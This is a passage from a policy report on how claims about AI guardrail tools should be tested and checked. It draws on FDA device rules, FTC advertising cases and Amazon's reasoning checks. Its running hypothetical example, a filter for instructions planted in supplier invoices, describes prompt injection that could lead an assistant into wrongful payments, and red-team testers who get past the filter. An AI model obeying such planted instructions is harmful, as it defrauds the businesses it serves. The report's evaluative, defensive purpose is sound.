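| 1 | Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | 12% |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| 2 | Epic | 0.83–0.86 | Not given |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model did better at every site, and this time the results matched Epic's own figures. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, roughly three in four alerts or more were still false, because few patients have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.

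The 60% detection rate is also somewhat inflated. Following Epic's advice, the team left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, since the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the rate there from 60% to about 42%. In August 2025, three years after the second version came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

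### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA loosened two of its guidance documents without first asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

By law, software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let that person review the reasons for a recommendation rather than rely mainly on it.

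The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single answer, or a risk score for a particular disease, as a device. Under the new text, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is still a device that needs review. Makers can also now describe their algorithms in less detail.

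The other document covers wellness products. The FDA had warned the company WHOOP that its blood pressure wearable was a medical device, because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosis. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) says that the revision "guts" that position. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood sugar can now count as a wellness product if it is non-invasive, makes no claims about disease and does not guide treatment, among other conditions.

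Then, on January 7, the FDA withdrew its own edition of N41 and issued no replacement.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a lightly corrected version issued on January 29, still classes software as a device if it detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, or if it gives recommendations to patients. The FDA withdrew its own copy of the IMDRF's N41, but the original still stands, and the corrected guidance links to it as one of the existing policies with which the agency "intends to be consistent". Makers therefore cannot be sure how much weight N41 carries in the United States.

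Lawyers who advise device companies disagreed about how much had changed. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) described a clear shift that would bring products to market faster and at lower cost. The FDA had moved two considerations, whether a decision is urgent and whether users trust software too readily, from the third condition to the fourth, which did not loosen the rules for urgent alarms. Sheppard Mullin thought the FDA had dropped both. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) saw no fundamental deregulation, and noted that the revision was announced as being about AI but contained almost nothing on how AI products could qualify.

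Gonzalez and Newberger welcomed much of the change, since they thought the FDA had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software. But they asked whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score without proper validation can mislead a doctor. The withdrawal of N41 drew sharper criticism. *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered* (techinhsr, 2026) criticized the FDA for removing the document with no press release or public consultation. A few months later, the FDA asked the public what guidance would help companies use digital health technologies in clinical research. *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) reported that the withdrawal seemed to fit the wider loosening but could also be seen as the result of an earlier regulatory mistake.

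### Good standards badly enforced, or the wrong kind of review?

One reading of this record is that the standards were sound but weakly enforced. N41 calls for clinical validation of every product, yet a quarter of the FDA's records on AI devices state that no clinical study was done. On this view, the gaps arose because the regulator recommended clinical evidence but accepted similarity to an older product instead. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

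The other reading is that review before sale costs too much and is poorly suited to software that changes. A model can behave differently in every hospital, so even an excellent study before release would not have shown where each of the four health systems should set Epic's threshold. The software also changes after the review, although change control plans agreed in advance are meant to help manage this. Large trials are slow and expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more of them, acknowledge that such trials bring a start-up little immediate return.

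Rules can also create pointless work. According to Covington, the 2022 guidance seemed to push makers to list several options for a doctor even when only one made medical sense. The burden may also fall unevenly. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, cautious small companies asked the FDA about products much like those large technology companies were already selling, and learned that theirs counted as devices. These sources are industry lawyers and they don't quantify the burden, but their examples are specific enough to take seriously.

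The cost argument is much stronger against large outcome trials than against basic accuracy checks. The Michigan team needed only about ten months of records from one hospital and didn't have to change any patient's care. Epic or any large customer could have done something similar before hundreds of hospitals switched the alert on. Local variation is a good reason to add tests at each site, rather than to skip the test before release.

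Neither side can show what would have happened under different rules, because no comparable group of AI devices reached American hospitals without review, and recall counts don't show how many bad products the process kept out or how many good ones it delayed. The evidence favours the first reading in that makers often sell products without public clinical evidence that would be affordable to collect, and the second in that evidence from before the sale becomes outdated or doesn't apply in new settings.

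### What carries over to guardrails

The most useful lesson from Epic is that a buyer should ask how a guardrail vendor decided which messages were harmful (the reference standard), and whether any of the tool's inputs reveal that decision. A vendor might train and test its filter on messages that human moderators had already removed. The filter could then score very well by finding what moderators find, and the test would not detect the harmful messages that both miss.

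The results of independent tests also need to reach customers who have already bought the product. The first large outside test of Epic's alert appeared three years after its release, and the old version remained in use after a better one came out. Many guardrail tools run on the vendor's servers, so a bad version is easier to replace than it is in a hospital, but deployers who have downloaded a tool may keep an old copy for years.

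The FDA's distinction between devices and other software is a rough guide to which guardrail tools need the most evidence. Software can be exempt from device rules partly because a professional has time to examine the reasons for its output and disagree. A guardrail tool that passes doubtful messages to a trained reviewer might meet a similar condition if the reviewer really has the time, but a filter that blocks a message in a fifth of a second without explanation would not.

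The wellness rules show the risk of relying too heavily on how a maker describes its product. A customer with high blood pressure may use a sensor the same way whether its maker calls it a medical device or a wellness product. A guardrail vendor could likewise call its crisis detector a "conversation quality signal" and avoid any standard written for crisis detectors, while deployers kept using it to decide who sees a hotline number.

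## What may a vendor claim, and on what evidence?

A vendor can have sound evidence and still advertise more than it supports. Sluice, a hypothetical tool, scans suppliers' emails and invoices for planted instructions before an AI assistant reads them and prepares payments. Its vendor could make five kinds of claim, from a plain description of the tool to a promise that the whole product is safe.

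### A ladder of claims

For each claim, the table shows the minimum evidence a vendor would need, a sentence the vendor could write with that evidence, and one it could not. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Permissible | Impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the tool does | A written specification, and tests that show the tool carries it out | "Sluice scans e-mails and invoices for instructions addressed to an AI assistant." | "Sluice stops prompt injection." |
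| 2. How it scores on a named test | The version, settings and dataset, and both error rates with intervals, on items the tool has not seen | "On Test A, Sluice 2.3 caught 96% of planted instructions and flagged 1% of harmless documents." | "Sluice is 98% accurate." |
| 3. How it performs for stated users and settings | Items drawn from that setting, a stated reference standard, and separate results for each language and important group | "In English documents at four building firms, Sluice 2.3 caught 93% of planted instructions and flagged 1 in 500 harmless documents." | "Sluice protects businesses of every kind." |
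| 4. That it reduces harm | A comparison with and without the tool, around a named host model, that also counts the harm from false alarms | "In a six-month randomised trial around the host model Larch 4, 20 firms with Sluice had 9 wrongful payments and 20 without it had 31. Sluice delayed 140 genuine invoices." | "Sluice prevents 93% of attacks." |
| 5. That it makes a product safe or compliant | No evidence about the tool alone is enough | "Sluice keeps a log that you can use in your own security review." | "With Sluice, your assistant is safe and compliant." |

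Most of the claims a vendor may not make state a true finding too broadly. For example, a vendor whose tool detects 93% of attacks may not say that it "prevents 93% of attacks", because the assistant would have ignored the instructions in some of those attacks anyway.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) gives a good example of a claim about a named test. Its guardrail combines a language model with explicit logical rules. On XSTest, the guardrail cut the rate at which the host model complied with unsafe prompts from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a general model acted as judge. The paper names the test and the baseline, and says that another AI model graded the answers. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so 0.5% is presumably one prompt, and the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 2.8%.

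Nobody has shown that real users received fewer harmful answers, but leaving out the words "on XSTest" would make the result sound like proof of reduced harm.

A vendor that admits it has tested its tool only on English documents may lose customers to a competitor that has done no more testing but advertises "global protection."

### Can an add-on make a product safe?

No test of Sluice alone could show that it makes an assistant safe, because the deployer controls the rest of the product. If the deployer switched to a host model that follows planted instructions more readily, the product would become less safe even though Sluice had not changed.

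"Safe" also covers harms that the tool doesn't look for. Sluice might catch every planted instruction, and the assistant could still pay the wrong supplier because it misread an invoice. Claims of compliance have a similar problem, since laws often require things no filter can do. A medical device maker, for example, has to investigate serious incidents and report them to the regulator.

The best reply comes from formal proof. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses a mathematically proven procedure to check whether each action an AI agent proposes is allowed under a formal policy, given the trusted records and the agent's earlier actions. A company might forbid its assistant from paying more than $500 to an account no employee has approved. If every payment has to pass such a check, no wording can get a forbidden payment through, whatever the host model does. The vendor could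 then claim that the product complies with this rule, a stronger claim than any detection rate could support.

This reply is convincing for rules that someone can write down exactly. But the guarantee in *LEANGUARD* holds only relative to the formal rules and the check's trusted inputs. If a thief gets a false account onto the approved list, the check will allow payments to that account. The deployer also has to send every payment through the check, keep the list correct and choose a sensible rule. Once the vendor states these conditions, it is making a claim about the tool and the deployer's system together. And for many harms, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves, nobody has an exact rule that a proof could use.

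### Amazon's "up to 99%"

Amazon sells a guardrail that uses formal logic to compare a chatbot's answer with a company's written rules, for example on who qualifies for a mortgage. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (August 2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models.

The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), instead calls the measure "verification accuracy". AWS repeated the original wording in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. None of the three announcements names the test data or explains which errors count toward the figure.

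The checks work in three steps:

1. A language model turns the company's policy document into formal rules and variables. An expert can review and correct them, but this is optional.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into the same formal terms. By default, all of them have to agree.
3. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical formulas, determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or could be true or false depending on facts that nobody has stated.

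*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's own paper on the checks (An, Bayless and colleagues), gives an example in which the solver caught an error that two Claude models had accepted. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says she can't afford it. The answer looks right because a ticket costs $35.75 with the senior discount and tax. But the park also sells discounted credit, and the solver found that she could get in for about $35.34 by buying $15 of credit for $9.

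Only the solver's work is a proof, and the language model's translation can be wrong. Suppose a policy gives a discount to people "65 or over", and the model translates this as "over 65". The solver would then prove, with no logical error, that a 65-year-old must pay full price. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which describes a different system for translating language into logic, warns against using that system's output in medical devices or other safety-critical applications until an independent expert has reviewed it, even if the output has passed the system's own checks.

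AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* discloses that the checks rely on language models to translate text into formal logic, and that a "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables capture. For example, if no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, the checks might approve a student's claim that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake one. The checks work only in US English, give no protection against prompt injection, and report problems without blocking anything.

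In June 2026, Amazon added tools for improving policies. AWS's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), says that "the quality of validation results depends on how well a policy is defined". Each customer defines its own policy, so no single accuracy figure can hold for every customer.

Amazon doesn't say where the 99% comes from. The nearest published evidence is the company's paper, whose first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared three months after the August announcement and reports "soundness" above 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They give these results for a public test of questions about policies, with three translations that all had to agree:

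| | Answer follows from the policy | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Checks approve the answer | 169 | 10 |
| Checks do not approve it | 962 | 548 |

The checks wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers, so soundness was 99.4%, though a program that never approved anything would score 100%. The checks approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%, and 42% of all their decisions were right. Most buyers would probably take "accuracy at detecting correct responses" to mean one of these lower figures.

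An approval is also less than 99.4% certain to be right, since 10 of the 179 approved answers (5.6%) were wrong. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the same answers with extended reasoning, 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude approved 55% of the correct answers, so the checks' higher soundness comes largely from approving so few answers.

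This design is defensible because the team chose to avoid wrong approvals even if the checks withheld many correct answers, and a bank might want that if its staff can handle the rest. The results also depend on the settings. With only one translation, the checks approved 28% of the correct answers, but soundness fell to 98.4%, below the team's target of 99%. Amazon may also have better results from customers who have carefully reviewed their policies.

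The words "up to" would still make the claim hard to test, because they set a maximum but no minimum. A customer whose checks were right 60% of the time could not show that the advertisement was false.

The reference to proof creates a different problem. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) says that AWS's reasoning tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". This is true of the solver but not of the language models that supply its formulas. The Sydney announcement promises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing", yet a figure like 99% can only come from testing. It also says that the checks help companies meet regulatory requirements, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for a promise of compliance.

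A claim that matched the published evidence might read: "On one public test, our checks approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers and 10 of 558 incorrect ones. The logic is proved, but the language models that translate your policy and your chatbot's answers can make mistakes." This wording would be less attractive in an advertisement, but a buyer could use it to estimate how many answers staff would have to check.

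### What US advertising law requires

In the United States, advertisers need evidence for an objective claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, calls this evidence a "reasonable basis" in its policy statement on advertising substantiation (FTC, 1984). Advertisers need it for implied claims as well as express ones. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the level of proof it advertises. If an ad doesn't state a level of proof, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

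A vendor that advertises a claim before testing it breaks the rule, even if later tests support the claim. The FTC may consider those results when deciding whether to bring a case, but they don't excuse the lack of evidence when the claim was first made. Three recent cases involve products that resemble guardrail tools.

**Workado** sold a detector of AI-written text, mainly to marketers and other writers, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company took both the model and the figure from an undergraduate thesis by Norwegian students, who had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado never tested it on marketing text, so it had in effect presented a score from a specific test as the accuracy its customers could expect. In the students' published results for other kinds of writing,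 the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

In its press release, the FTC also misstated the product's accuracy on general text as 53% and compared the product to a coin toss. The complaint shows that 53.2% is a detection rate, and a detector that classifies up to 74.5% of mixed texts correctly does better than chance. The case against the 98.3% claim was strong enough without this mistake.

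The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence.

Evolv sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Evolv had promised good performance on both missed weapons and false alarms, but reducing the first greatly increased the second.

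Evolv also promoted a test by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". But according to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a favourable 25-page version and withheld a 52-page version, in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives.

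Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), let certain schools cancel their contracts. It also bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or test results, even through a product's name. By the same logic, a vendor that called its filter "InjectionProof" would be making a claim that needs evidence.

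**accessiBe** is the closest precedent for a promise to make a whole product compliant. It sold a website add-on, starting at $490 a year, and claimed it would make any site meet the main international accessibility guidelines within 48 hours. The FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd* describes sites that blind people still couldn't use properly. On one, the text for screen readers described a picture of meat as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". The company's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked.

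The add-on had limits much like those of a guardrail tool. It didn't repair PDF files, videos, or payment pages hosted by another company. accessiBe disclosed such limits, if at all, in its terms of service and other places where few buyers would look. The FTC announced the settlement in January 2025 and reports that the final order required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may not claim that its automated products make any website compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence.

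All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The cases also don't establish what evidence is sufficient for an AI product. Evolv's order requires methods that are "generally accepted in the profession", but guardrail testers have no generally accepted method yet. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about a model's training and testing.

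The general rule also doesn't require companies to publish their evidence, which the FTC normally requests in private. Amazon may therefore have good evidence, unseen by customers, for its 99% figure. The order proposed for Workado went further. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company would have to describe its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. Guardrail vendors could do the same voluntarily.

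### A sample label

The label below is for Sluice, and everything in it is invented. The vendor has tested the tool on documents from its stated users but has not run a live trial, so it can't yet claim to reduce harm. The detection rate is 93%. Without Sluice, however, the host model would have followed only 52 of the 400 planted instructions, and Sluice caught 35 of those, or 67%. A vendor might prefer to omit that comparison, but it is more informative to a buyer than the detection rate.

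The results against attackers expire sooner than the others because attackers change their methods faster than suppliers change the way they write invoices.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Sluice 2.3, alarm threshold 0.6 |
| Intended use | Flags instructions addressed to an AI assistant in English e-mails and invoices that building firms receive from suppliers. An employee reviews every alarm before the assistant reads the document. |
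| Not intended for | Other languages, scanned documents, chat messages, or blocking without human review |
| Host model | Larch 4, release of September 2, 2026 |
| Test dates | October 5–16, 2026 |
| Test data | 400 separately written instructions, each placed in a different real document, and 6,000 harmless documents chosen at random from four firms. The vendor used none of them in training. |
| Reference standard | Two security analysts labelled each document independently, and a third settled disagreements (kappa 0.88). |
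| Detection rate | 93.0% (372 of 400; 95% interval 90.1% to 95.1%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20% (12 of 6,000; 95% interval 0.11% to 0.35%) |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 32% if 1 document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction; about 4% if 1 in 10,000 does |
| Effect around the host model | Larch 4 followed 52 of the 400 instructions without Sluice and 17 with it, if reviewers stop every document that Sluice correctly flags. No live trial. |
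| Attackers who adapt | Three professional testers spent up to 20 hours each and could see the tool's verdicts. All three got an instruction past Sluice, the first after 6 hours. |
| Known failures | Caught only 11 of 30 instructions in Spanish. Flagged 9 of 40 harmless e-mails about security training. Cannot read text inside images. |
| Who ran the tests | The vendor. No independent assessor has checked the results. |
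| Expiry | Results against attackers: January 16, 2027. All other results: October 16, 2027. Everything expires at once if the tool's version, the threshold or the host model changes. |

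## Who should check the claims?

Sluice's vendor ran every test listed on its label, and nobody else has checked the results. Whether a buyer should accept this depends on what happens when the tool fails. Medical regulators reason the same way in N41. Under the FDA edition, makers of some low-risk software may "self-declare" that their evidence is adequate, if national law allows it. Independent review matters more in the two highest of N41's four risk categories.

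N41 describes an independent reviewer as someone who played no significant part in developing the software, has nothing to gain from it, and can judge objectively whether the evidence supports the intended purpose. Besides regulators, N41 accepts a third party acting for a regulator, the editorial board of a peer-reviewed journal, or "non-conflicted" experts inside the company. Using internal experts might work at a large device maker with separate divisions, but at a start-up where every employee owns shares, everyone has something to gain. Journal reviewers are usually independent, but they rarely rerun the tests.

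### Risk tiers for guardrail tools

A version of N41's risk table for guardrail tools could use the severity of the harm and whatever else stands in its way:

| Harm if the tool fails | Tool is the only barrier | Tool is one of several barriers | Tool advises a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Minor | II | I | I |

Harm is critical if a failure could contribute to a death, a lasting injury or damage to a great many people. It is serious if the loss would be hard to repair, such as a stolen payment or leaked medical records, and minor if the worst result is a rude answer or wasted time. False alarms count as failures, so the harm is critical if a filter could block someone's request for urgent help.

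Three examples show how the table works:

- **A swear-word filter on a shop's chatbot.** The harm is minor, and the host model rarely swears anyway, so this is tier I.
- **Sluice.** A stolen payment is a serious harm. The host model ignores most planted instructions by itself, so Sluice is one of several barriers and belongs in tier II. With a host model that obeyed most of them, and no person approving payments, it would move to tier III.
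- **A crisis detector that alone decides whether a chatbot user sees a hotline number.** This is tier IV. It would drop to tier III if the host model also offered crisis resources reliably, as Ash's nearly always did.

An employee looks at every alarm from Sluice, but nobody looks at the documents it passes, so Sluice does more than advise a reviewer. The right-hand column should apply only if a person sees every item, flagged or not.

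Deployers could also abuse the middle column by counting barriers that fail on the same cases, as Yang's two AI judges often did. A deployer that wants the lower tier should have to show by testing that its other barriers catch what the tool misses.

The tier applies to a particular use of the tool, and the vendor may not know every use. The vendor could state on the label the highest tier for which a suitable reviewer has checked the evidence. A deployer with a riskier use would then know that the checked evidence is not enough.

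### The CORE-MD score

These tiers ignore how good the existing evidence is. A European research consortium, CORE-MD, has proposed a score for medical AI that takes this into account. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025), in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*, give a product between one and three points on each of four questions:

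1. How strong is the link between the output and the condition, and how easily can a person check the output?
2. How widely has the maker tested the product? Tests in many outside settings earn one point, and tests only in the setting that supplied the training data earn three.
3. How serious is the condition?
4. Does the output inform care, drive it, or diagnose or treat?

The total runs from 4 to 12, and a higher score means more risk. The maker should run extensive clinical studies before approval if questions 3 and 4 add up to at least 5, or if questions 2, 3 and 4 add up to at least 6. Otherwise, the maker may be able to collect more of the evidence after release.

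Sluice would probably get 2 points for seriousness and 2 for its role, for a total of 4. If its vendor had tested it only on documents from the firms that supplied the training data, it would get 3 more points for testing, and its total of 7 would be well over the limit. If the vendor had tested it at many unrelated firms, the total would be 5. A vendor that tests more widely now could therefore have less to do later, which seems a good incentive. A crisis detector would probably get 5 points for seriousness and role alone, so it would need a fuller study regardless of how much technical testing it had undergone.

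Rademakers and colleagues do not lower the score just because a maker plans to have a person check the output. The maker can't know how skilled that person will be, and no rigorous method yet exists for preventing people from trusting software too readily. Rademakers and colleagues do give credit for human review when a person can see at a glance whether the output is right, as when software outlines an organ on a scan. A reviewer can check a flagged message almost as easily, but can't check an unflagged one that never reaches the queue.

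The score has no official status. It rests mainly on agreement among experts, 80% of whom supported the idea of a scoring system, and its developers say it now needs scientific evaluation. They also advise scoring a product by its most critical possible use, because people may use it for things the maker didn't intend. A guardrail vendor that sells to anyone should probably score its product the same way.

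### Six possible checkers

Nobody is ideal on all counts. The ratings below are rough judgments:

| Checker | Access to evidence | Skill | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Complete, except for deployers' traffic | High | None | Low |
| Deployer | Its own traffic and settings | Varies widely | Fairly good | Low per test, high if every customer repeats it |
| Academic team | Usually what any customer can see | High in testing, lower in specialist subjects | Usually good | Low for buyers |
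| Accredited assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the accreditation | Weaker if the vendor chooses and pays | High |
| Insurer | Whatever it demands before giving cover | Good on losses, less certain on AI | Has its own money at risk | Part of the premium |
| Government body | Potentially the best, if the law compels disclosure | Scarce | Good towards vendors | Public money |

**Vendors** know their tools best. *Independent Evaluations*, a 2024 report from the US government agency NTIA, describes companies' internal evaluations of AI as more mature and robust than independent ones, and suggests that pressure to publish can make a company less honest with itself. But it also considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves leniently. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop covered in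 Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that when companies write their own tests and grade themselves, the results can be biased and may not apply elsewhere.

The AI Guardrails Index, for example, compares 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and mentions of competitors. It is one of the few earlier comparisons to report speed. But its publisher, Guardrails AI, sells guardrail tools, and Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products top most of the categories.

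The company may simply make good products. It could also win without cheating, because a vendor builds its tools around its own definitions of harm and may then write the test around the same definitions. If a vendor counts "Is there anything cheaper?" as a mention of a competitor, its tool will flag the question and a rival's tool may not. Such an index is probably more useful for comparing the rivals with one another than for comparing them with the publisher.

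**Deployers** can check whether the tool works for them. American clinical laboratories already do this with the tests they buy. Except for the simplest tests, a laboratory has to show that it can match the maker's stated accuracy and precision before it reports patient results. It also has to check that the maker's normal values suit its patients. If it modifies a test, it must establish the test's performance itself. Under the same rule, a deployer that moved the alarm threshold outside the vendor's tested range, or wrote its own policy, could no longer rely on the vendor's figures.

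An acceptance test can be fairly small. Suppose a building firm tries Sluice on 100 new planted instructions and 1,000 of its own harmless invoices. If the label is right, Sluice should catch about 93 of the instructions and flag about two invoices. It would have only about a 2% chance of catching 87 or fewer instructions, and a similar chance of flagging six or more invoices. Either result would be a good reason to call the vendor.

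This test would expose a grossly false claim but not a mild exaggeration. A tool that really caught only 85% of the instructions would still catch 88 or more about a quarter of the time. Many small firms also have nobody who can write convincing planted instructions. A trade association could write them once and let its members share the results.

**Academic teams** have produced some of the best public evidence, including BELLS-O, but a research paper usually describes the tools at one point in time. Waibl and colleagues consider GuardBench, which combines 40 datasets, the closest open equivalent to their own benchmark, but it predates the current guardrail tools and reports neither cost nor speed. Some well-known safety benchmarks, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are designed to test the host model. People sometimes run their prompts through a guardrail tool, which can give misleading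 results because such attacks often exploit the weaknesses of one particular model, and the score may partly reflect which model that was.

**Accredited assessors** are people or firms whose competence another body has checked. They can ask for documents that an academic team would never see. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that few existing methods cover both how a company builds an AI system and what the system does in use, and it offers a framework for both. An assessor who read only Sluice's procedures might find them excellent and never learn that Sluice misses most instructions in Spanish.

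**Insurers** that have to pay when an AI agent sends money to a thief have a reason to look for weak guardrails before they sell a policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance for AI agents with a certificate called AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute. It pairs the certificate with SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, and includes technical tests of the agent that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai calls the offering promising, but runs a firm that sells AI assessments.

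Quarterly tests suit a product that people attack, but AIUC-1 covers AI agents, so a guardrail tool is tested only as part of an agent. A vendor could not honestly use one customer's certificate to advertise its tool to everyone else. Insurers also care mainly about losses they have to cover, and a false alarm that keeps a distressed person from getting help might cost them nothing.

**Government bodies** have so far concentrated on the most capable models. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary government review of such models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. No such review exists for add-on filters, but face recognition testing offers a good precedent. For years, the US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition software from many companies on images that it keeps private, and has published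 the results by name. A private collection of attacks and harmless messages, refreshed every few months, would solve two of the main problems with guardrail testing by preventing vendors from training on the test items or choosing them.

With these strengths and weaknesses in mind, the work could be divided roughly as follows:

- Tier I: the vendor declares its own results and publishes a full label.
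- Tier II: the deployer also runs an acceptance test.
- Tier III: an independent assessor also repeats the main tests on items the vendor has never seen.
- Tier IV: someone other than the vendor chooses the assessor, who also tests the tool around the host model, hires people to attack it, and returns at fixed intervals.

Most guardrail tools would probably not need an outside assessor for most uses. This matters because there are few good assessors and many small vendors.

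### Conflicts of interest

The most obvious problem is money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. An assessor with four clients will hesitate to write a harsh report if it could lose one of them. If the FTC's allegations are right, Evolv's supposedly independent test is a warning.

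Rules against such conflicts are harder to write than they look. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator has to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control it.
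- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence developers have through their control of future access. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the developer decides whom to invite next time. Bak-Coleman is a fierce critic of the forum, and these gaps show what its rules permit, not that any evaluator has distorted a result. But the examples are realistic. An assessor who hopes to work for a vendor next year can gain from a favorable assessment, even without shares or a current contract.

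Guardrail tools are in some ways easier to check than unreleased AI models. Anyone can download Llama Guard or buy access to Amazon's tool, so an assessor often doesn't need an invitation from the vendor. Buying the tool as an ordinary customer also prevents the vendor from supplying a specially tuned version. Licence terms may prevent assessors from publishing what they find, since some software companies forbid customers to publish test results. A large deployer could refuse to agree to such a term.

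For assessments that do need the vendor's help, a few rules seem worth having. The assessor should disclose all money, job offers and family ties from the past few years. Before the test begins, the two sides should announce it, fix the fee, and agree that the vendor cannot block publication. A firm that helped design a tool shouldn't assess it. Desai adds that an assessor should state what it left out, because customers can mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement. A New York State bill, A. 11636, would let a state office bar verifiers' employees from working for leading AI developers for a period after they leave the verifier. That would make it harder to reward a favorable report with a job, though it might also discourage skilled people from working for verifiers.

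### Evidence that has to stay confidential

Some evidence loses its value once it is public. Test items, for example, may end up in training data. A complete report on successful attacks would show attackers how to repeat them. Vendors also have ordinary trade secrets, such as how they collected their training examples.

The FDA has a way of handling this for medical devices, called a device master file. It works like this:

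1. A supplier, such as the maker of a special plastic, sends the FDA a confidential file about its product.
2. A device maker that uses the plastic applies to sell its device. The supplier gives it a letter that allows the FDA to consult the file.
3. The FDA reads the file as part of that application, without showing it to the device maker.

The FDA considers only whether the information in the file is good enough for the device in question, and does not approve the file itself. The same file could therefore support one application and not another.

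This arrangement fits guardrail tools well, with the vendor as the supplier and the deployer as the device maker. A vendor could give an independent assessor its training data, private test sets, known failures and attack reports. A bank considering the tool could then ask the assessor whether any test items had appeared in the training data, or how the tool performed on questions about loans. The assessor could answer without revealing the test items. Answers that satisfy the bank might not satisfy a mental health service.

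The FDA has legal powers and long experience of keeping secrets, but nobody has a comparable role for guardrail tools. Secrecy can also hide poor evidence, so the vendor should still publish its error rates, test dates and intended use, and keep only the underlying material in the confidential file.

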